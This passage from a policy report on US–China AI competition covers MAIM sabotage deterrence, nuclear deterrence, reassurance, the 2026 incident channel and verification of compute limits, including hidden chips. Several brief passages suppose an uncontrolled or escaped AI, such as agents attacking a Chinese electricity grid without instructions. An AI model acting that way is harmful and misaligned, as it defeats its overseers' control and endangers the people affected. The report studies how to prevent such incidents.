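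A leading country that lost control of its AI would usually lose power. It would be the first to suffer, although the damage might spread to other countries. The political effects of AGI could also strengthen or weaken the leader. Stokes recommends that Washington cushion AGI's effects on American society and offer other countries AI that does not needlessly restrict their choices. A government that neglected these measures could win the technical contest and then face unrest at home and resentment from its allies.

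### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon, also writing in Perry World House's collection, mainly argues that AGI would not cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear power can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet it can deter an invasion without help from a powerful ally.

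Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and almost every government cares more about its own survival than its enemies care about overthrowing it.

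To escape this situation, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them. The attack would have to hit submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at almost the same time. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligence would struggle to know whether its estimate of success was right.

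The rival would meanwhile take countermeasures. It could deploy more decoys or isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Fearon notes that if AI made it possible to track submarines at sea, Russia could keep some in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai. Fearon thinks perfect defence looks even harder, because an attacker can overwhelm or avoid almost any shield.

Fearon's conclusion depends on what AGI is assumed to be able to do. He concedes that nuclear deterrence would fail if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because nobody could plan against such a machine. Racing to build it would also make little sense, since no government could be trusted with that much power.

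*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) takes the opposite view, that a large lead in AI could allow a nuclear power to disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation. New submarines take years to build, so a rival surprised by a sudden leap would have to rely on its existing forces and on quick measures such as decoys. But the attacker would also need time to build large numbers of new sensors, missiles or interceptors. A lead that lasts for years is therefore a much greater threat to deterrence than one that lasts for months. Hacking is the main exception, although Fearon expects that most of the damage from it would be temporary unless the attacker followed it with physical force.

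AI could make nuclear war more likely without making a disarming attack reliable. If a country became somewhat better at finding its rival's weapons, the rival would probably build more of them or put them on higher alert. The first country might then feel less safe and respond. This is a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Fearon thinks the main danger in a crisis would be each side's fear that the other was about to strike.

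### The American nuclear monopoly

The one modern precedent for a single country having a revolutionary weapon is the United States' nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift. It neither attacked the Soviet bomb programme nor forced the Soviet Union to withdraw from Eastern Europe.

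One reason was that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. A surprise attack would probably not have defeated the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American leaders were also unwilling to start another world war so soon after the last one. Soviet spies and scientists ended the monopoly sooner than many Americans had expected.

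People who believe in decisive strategic advantage can fairly reply that a lead in AI might compound in a way that the nuclear lead did not, since atomic bombs did not design better bombs or build the factories to make them. But the leader would still need enough weapons, a government willing to use them and enough time before its rival caught up. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that the nuclear comparison may exaggerate how soon superintelligence would have its effects. If so, the leader would have even less time to use its advantage.

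### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Patell and Guest point out that if rivals fear enough that a lead will bring dominance, they might attack to prevent it, even if dominance is technically impossible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose using this fear to create stability.

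*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that no great power could accept a rival's bid, because the rival could either keep control of a superintelligence and dominate everyone else, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. By this reasoning, neither side can expect to complete a bid for dominance, since each can disable the other's project.

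Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that governments should make it more stable by stating their limits clearly. They do not want to end competition. They favour keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and increasing US production of advanced chips to limit the damage from a crisis over Taiwan.

For such threats to keep the peace, four conditions must hold:

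- **Visibility.** Each side can tell when the other is close to a dangerous capability.
- **Ability.** Each side can delay the other's project for long enough to matter.
- **Credibility.** Each side believes that the other would carry out its threat.
- **Clear red lines.** Both sides know which actions would provoke a response.

*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford, 2025) questions the first two conditions, arguing that governments know much less about a rival's progress in AI than about its missiles. Even METR's investigators at Anthropic, who had internal data and willing staff, could give only a very wide range for the pace of progress, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information. Defenders of MAIM can reply that the largest data centres are easy to see and that spies have often penetrated AI companies. But governments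 cannot tell from a building what its chips are computing, so they might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

Delaney and Wildeford also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state. A developer could recover if its staff's knowledge and copies of its model survived. In the worked example, a leader interrupted for three months would lose the equivalent of 15 months of progress at the old pace, but would still be four months ahead when it resumed. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that sabotage need not stop a project permanently, because a state that expects repeated interruptions has less reason to start one. This argument is stronger for a large, slow project than for one that needs only a few more weeks.

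Better security at AI developers is desirable for most other reasons, but it also makes a rival less able to prevent a lead, and a threatened government has strong reasons to hide its projects.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), worry that MAIM could lead to escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, a country carries out its threat only after a nuclear attack, so both sides are safe as long as neither attacks. Under MAIM, a country has to act first, in peacetime, against work that its rival may regard as legitimate research. The rival could mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war and respond with force.

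A government that understood this might hesitate to act, which weakens the threat. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND doubt that a preventive attack would often look attractive, and some historical cases support them. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme during the American nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 but did not. Advocates of MAIM can reply that a country may start with mild responses and become more forceful only if its rival persists. A threat to escalate gradually is easier to believe than a threat of immediate war, although a mild response may not stop the project.

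Fearon's argument also casts doubt on the threat's credibility. MAIM assumes that a state would run enormous risks to stop a rival from dominating it. The state would have much less reason to take those risks if its nuclear weapons would protect it whatever AI its rival had. The threat is therefore most believable to people who think superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, and governments may disagree about whether it could. Researchers also disagree widely about how likely rivals are to go to war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at one extreme and work by Burdette and colleagues at the other.

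In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a "bid for dominance" is too vague a red line to deter anyone reliably, because it depends on what a government intends. A useful red line would refer to something rivals can check, and would come early enough for them to respond. The usual candidate is fully automated AI research, but automation increases gradually, and no percentage on Anthropic's automation index, for example, marks an obvious boundary. Stokes likewise warns that AGI may not arrive as a single observable event.

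Vague limits can still deter, since a state unsure where the line is may stay well away from it. But it may also cross the line without realising, or conclude from its rival's silence that there is no line. The chapter on theft in Perry World House's collection distinguishes using force against a country that has broken safety standards known to everyone from attacking because of a guess about what it might do next. Judged by that distinction, MAIM is closer to a description of a dangerous situation than to a finished policy.

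### Reassurance as an alternative

Reassurance, as well as threats, could help prevent a preventive war. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They present this as serving American interests, since a war with another nuclear power would be a disaster for the United States too. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at some points designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning.

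Promises of this kind are hard to believe, for two reasons. The first is that a country with overwhelming power might no longer fear the penalties that once made it keep its word, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. For example, a government could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that breaking its word would damage its reputation. But an aggressive government might make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage, because it would gain more from domination than it lost in reputation. The second reason is that even if today's leaders are sincere, new leaders may replace them, or they may change once domination is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*.

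Hendrycks and Adam Khoja conclude that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest think this conclusion is premature. If a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, hardly any promise would reassure it. In practice, the rival would probably be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain it and what the United States would do with it. A modest improvement in trust could then make war look worse than waiting.

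Any such reassurance would also have to cover private companies, because rivals may not distinguish them from their government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the win as an extension of American state power.

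## Whether the two governments can make agreements and check them

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit what AI systems anyone may build.

### The record up to September 2026

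The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them in California. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi achieved more at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. However, neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise.

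President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and they agreed to set up a trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, under their trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the state broadcaster CCTV.

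Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) records that, before the main meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He was at best half right about China, since The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi used the summit to urge safeguards.

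After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments, which differ in small ways:

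| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

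The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses the term. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the name does not mean the two governments are discussing machines far more capable than people. The difference in wording would matter for a treaty, which would have to define the systems it covered, but it hardly matters for an exchange of views.

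According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups. The Chinese list also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### What the November meeting produced

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not offer to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

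Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account is much less specific and mentions no military pledge. In the report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

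Even Bessent's version can be interpreted loosely. An officer who approves a computer's list of 500 targets in ten minutes is "involved" in the decision, and the two governments have not published a definition of a major action. The Lima statement was narrower but firmer, because both governments included it in their own accounts.

BigGo Finance reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's report mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue promised for November. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue.

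| Subject | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on risks and benefits | In both governments' September texts |
| A channel for incidents | In both texts, without a public definition of an incident |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Affirmed by both governments in 2024 |
| Humans in major military decisions | Announced by the United States only |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent, with no published result |
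| Limits on training, chips or releases | None |

### What an incident channel can do

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The real hotline was a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. It opened in August 1963, after important messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

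An AI channel could prevent the same kind of mistake. If a swarm of AI agents like OpenAI's attacked a Chinese electricity company without anyone's instructions, Beijing might suspect the American government. A quick warning through the channel could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the attack. In RAND's exercise about a rogue AI, the players' advice depended on whether they blamed China or the AI itself, and a warning could clarify which was responsible.

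However, a government knows when it has launched a missile, while it may learn of an AI incident only days later, from a company that would prefer to keep it quiet. The other side may also doubt the warning, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway AI system.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House text does not say what counts as an incident. A clear definition would help. The United States had earlier proposed covering incidents that threaten national security, but each government could interpret that to suit itself. "An AI system has entered networks in the other country without authorisation" would be harder to argue about. The United States and the Soviet Union named a specific kind of incident in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately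 of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation.

A call between the two governments also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Even a perfect communication channel would not limit what either country builds. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 warheads when the nuclear hotline opened and about 40,000 by 1986.

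### What checking a limit would require

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what their owners use them for and whether anyone has hidden some.

Location is the easiest of these to check. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, describes how a trusted server could send a chip a message and time how long the chip takes to return it, signed with a secret key that only that chip holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. The method can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in. It also fails if someone copies the chip's key.

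Checking how chips are used is harder, because companies and armed forces will not let a rival read their models. Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full log of the training run. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run under secure conditions and check whether the results matched the fingerprints. A developer who had secretly trained something else would have to produce a false log that passed every check.

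Modern training methods complicate inspection. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and is trained on the successful ones. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and this looks much like serving customers. Inspectors who watched only for traditional training could miss much of the training taking place.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), found that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods of checking compliance. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. To cheat undetected, a government would have to defeat all of the methods in use. But they also found that many of the technologies had not yet been built or seriously tested against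 attacks.

Both sides would also have to trust the inspection equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the risk that its H20 chips contained tracking functions or "backdoors". Beijing is therefore unlikely to accept inspection devices designed only by Americans, and Washington would probably not accept Chinese ones. A joint design that both sides could take apart would be more credible but slower to produce.

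### Hidden chips

The weakest link is the possibility of undeclared chips, since inspectors cannot monitor a chip they don't know exists. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. The time needed to break the 10²⁷ limit in secret is therefore 10²⁷ divided by 4 × 10¹⁴ times the number of chips. The last column assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result fourfold in a year, as Amodei guessed:

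| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the limit | Time for an equally good model a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 years | 2 years |
| 50,000 | 19 months | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 10 weeks |

Fifty thousand H100s would be about 5% of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. If spies and inspectors had a 30% chance each year of finding such a site, they would have about a 43% chance of finding it during the 19-month run but only 13% during the five-month run. A fixed limit would therefore become harder to enforce every year, and governments would have to keep lowering it.

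Many chips are already unaccounted for, including smuggled ones and an unknown number from Huawei. Buyers have probably scattered the smuggled chips among many sites, which makes them less useful for one large training run but also harder to count.

Inspectors could also look at electricity use. At OpenAI's average efficiency, 50,000 H100s would draw about 56 megawatts, and Huawei's less efficient chips would need more for the same work. But many ordinary factories use that much, so high power use could justify an inspection but would not prove that a site is running AI chips.

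Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. An AI agreement would also face the danger of undeclared sites, so it would need records from chip factories and memory suppliers, plus a right to inspect suspicious buildings. If every new chip were tracked from the factory, chips hidden before tracking began would gradually matter less, because old chips fail and become a smaller share of the total. Each year of delay in starting to track chips adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find.

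### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to put a new technology under international control failed. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, starting with uranium mining, and would look for secret work. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

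The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order: a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, then controls. It also wanted to keep its veto. That December, a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway writes that Stalin started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. On this view, almost no offer would have stopped him. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), blames Washington as well as Moscow and concludes that neither country would take the risks the other demanded. The United States tested two bombs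 in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and Congress passed a law that summer restricting the sharing of atomic secrets.

The dispute over who moves first carries over to AI almost unchanged. A freeze on training would leave the United States ahead, so China might ask for chips first, while the United States would want inspections first. Punishing violations would also still be a problem, because no court or council can force either country to comply.

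A fair exchange is easier to design for AI than it was for atomic bombs in 1946. Only the United States had bombs to give up then, and the Soviet Union would have had to promise never to learn how to make them. Chinese models are now months behind American ones, so both countries would be giving up something they could otherwise do soon. But AI companies already have enormous revenues and political influence, whereas the authority Baruch proposed would have taken over an industry that barely existed.

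The plan is a single case, and any one of several causes might have been enough to make it fail, so it is a poor guide to which obstacle matters most. Later agreements are more instructive. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A comparable first step for AI would cover only data centres large enough for satellites to find. It would miss a hidden stock of 50,000 chips, but it would restrain the largest projects without requiring either side to trust the other's records.

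### What one country can do alone

A country can also try to reassure a rival without an agreement. Patell and Guest propose a form of restraint in which the United States would convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, or threaten their survival. This would not require the United States to stop building powerful AI.

One approach is a *costly signal*, an action that a government with aggressive aims would be less willing to take. Some signals require money or effort whatever happens later. Others "tie hands" by penalizing the government only if it breaks its word. A public promise is the usual example.

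The penalty for breaking an agreement may be too small to deter cheating in this case, which is another example of the power shift problem. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a government that cheats by refusing to cooperate next time, but a country that dominates the world may not need their cooperation.

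A *foreclosure guarantee* is meant to solve this problem by making domination very difficult or impossible. It would be more convincing than a promise, but the most powerful versions depend on technology that does not exist. The paper's more practical measures include changing war powers and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. China could read such a document but could not easily check which model the Pentagon was running, so this reassurance also depends on verification. A change in war powers would be public, but Congress could reverse it.

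Reassurance does not have to be perfect to prevent a war. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can bring domination, a 50% chance that the United States will get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. The chance of all three is 10%. If Beijing would consider a preventive war only above 8%, lowering its fear of being trampled from 40% to 30% would prevent one, because the total would fall to 7.5%. But if Beijing were certain that AI can bring domination and that the United States will get there first, the same reassurance would lower the total only from 40% to 30%, and war would still look worthwhile. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect to catch up eventually, in which case the reassurance only has to last until then.

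### Why sceptics doubt both sides

Sceptics of talks with China fear that Beijing would use them to gain time, learn about American models or win concessions on chips. They have a precedent in the 2015 agreement on hacking, in which Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its companies. Security firms saw such attacks decline. The agreement may have had some effect, although China was also reorganising its military hackers at the time. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

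Discussing AI alongside tariffs adds to the worry about concessions, because negotiators could trade a safety measure for access to chips. So far, the talks have not visibly eased US restrictions on China's access to chips. The United States announced its new limits on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent told CNBC that the H200 remained the best Nvidia chip China could buy.

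How much China could gain also depends on the subject. A warning about an escaped agent reveals little that would help a rival build a better model. Methods for testing whether a model can design weapons are more sensitive, because a detailed test may show which capabilities matter and how to measure progress towards them. The two sides could start with warnings and general testing standards and keep the dangerous details to themselves.

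Sceptics have at least as strong a case for doubting Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty, and a later president could still leave it, as Trump left a nuclear missile treaty with Russia in 2019. China would therefore have good reason to doubt that the United States would keep to an agreement.

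The two governments can take smaller steps without Senate approval, such as opening a communication channel, practising its use and defining what counts as an incident. They could also pass matching national limits on AI development, with each side free to drop its own if the other cheated. That would suit governments that reject international control, but it would work only if each could see what the other was doing.

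Political attitudes can also change quickly after a scare. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis began, and signed the test ban less than two months later. By then, seismologists and other scientists had spent years working out how to detect nuclear explosions. Chip inspectors do not yet have comparable tools, so a serious AI incident could make both governments willing to accept a limit before either could check that the other was complying.
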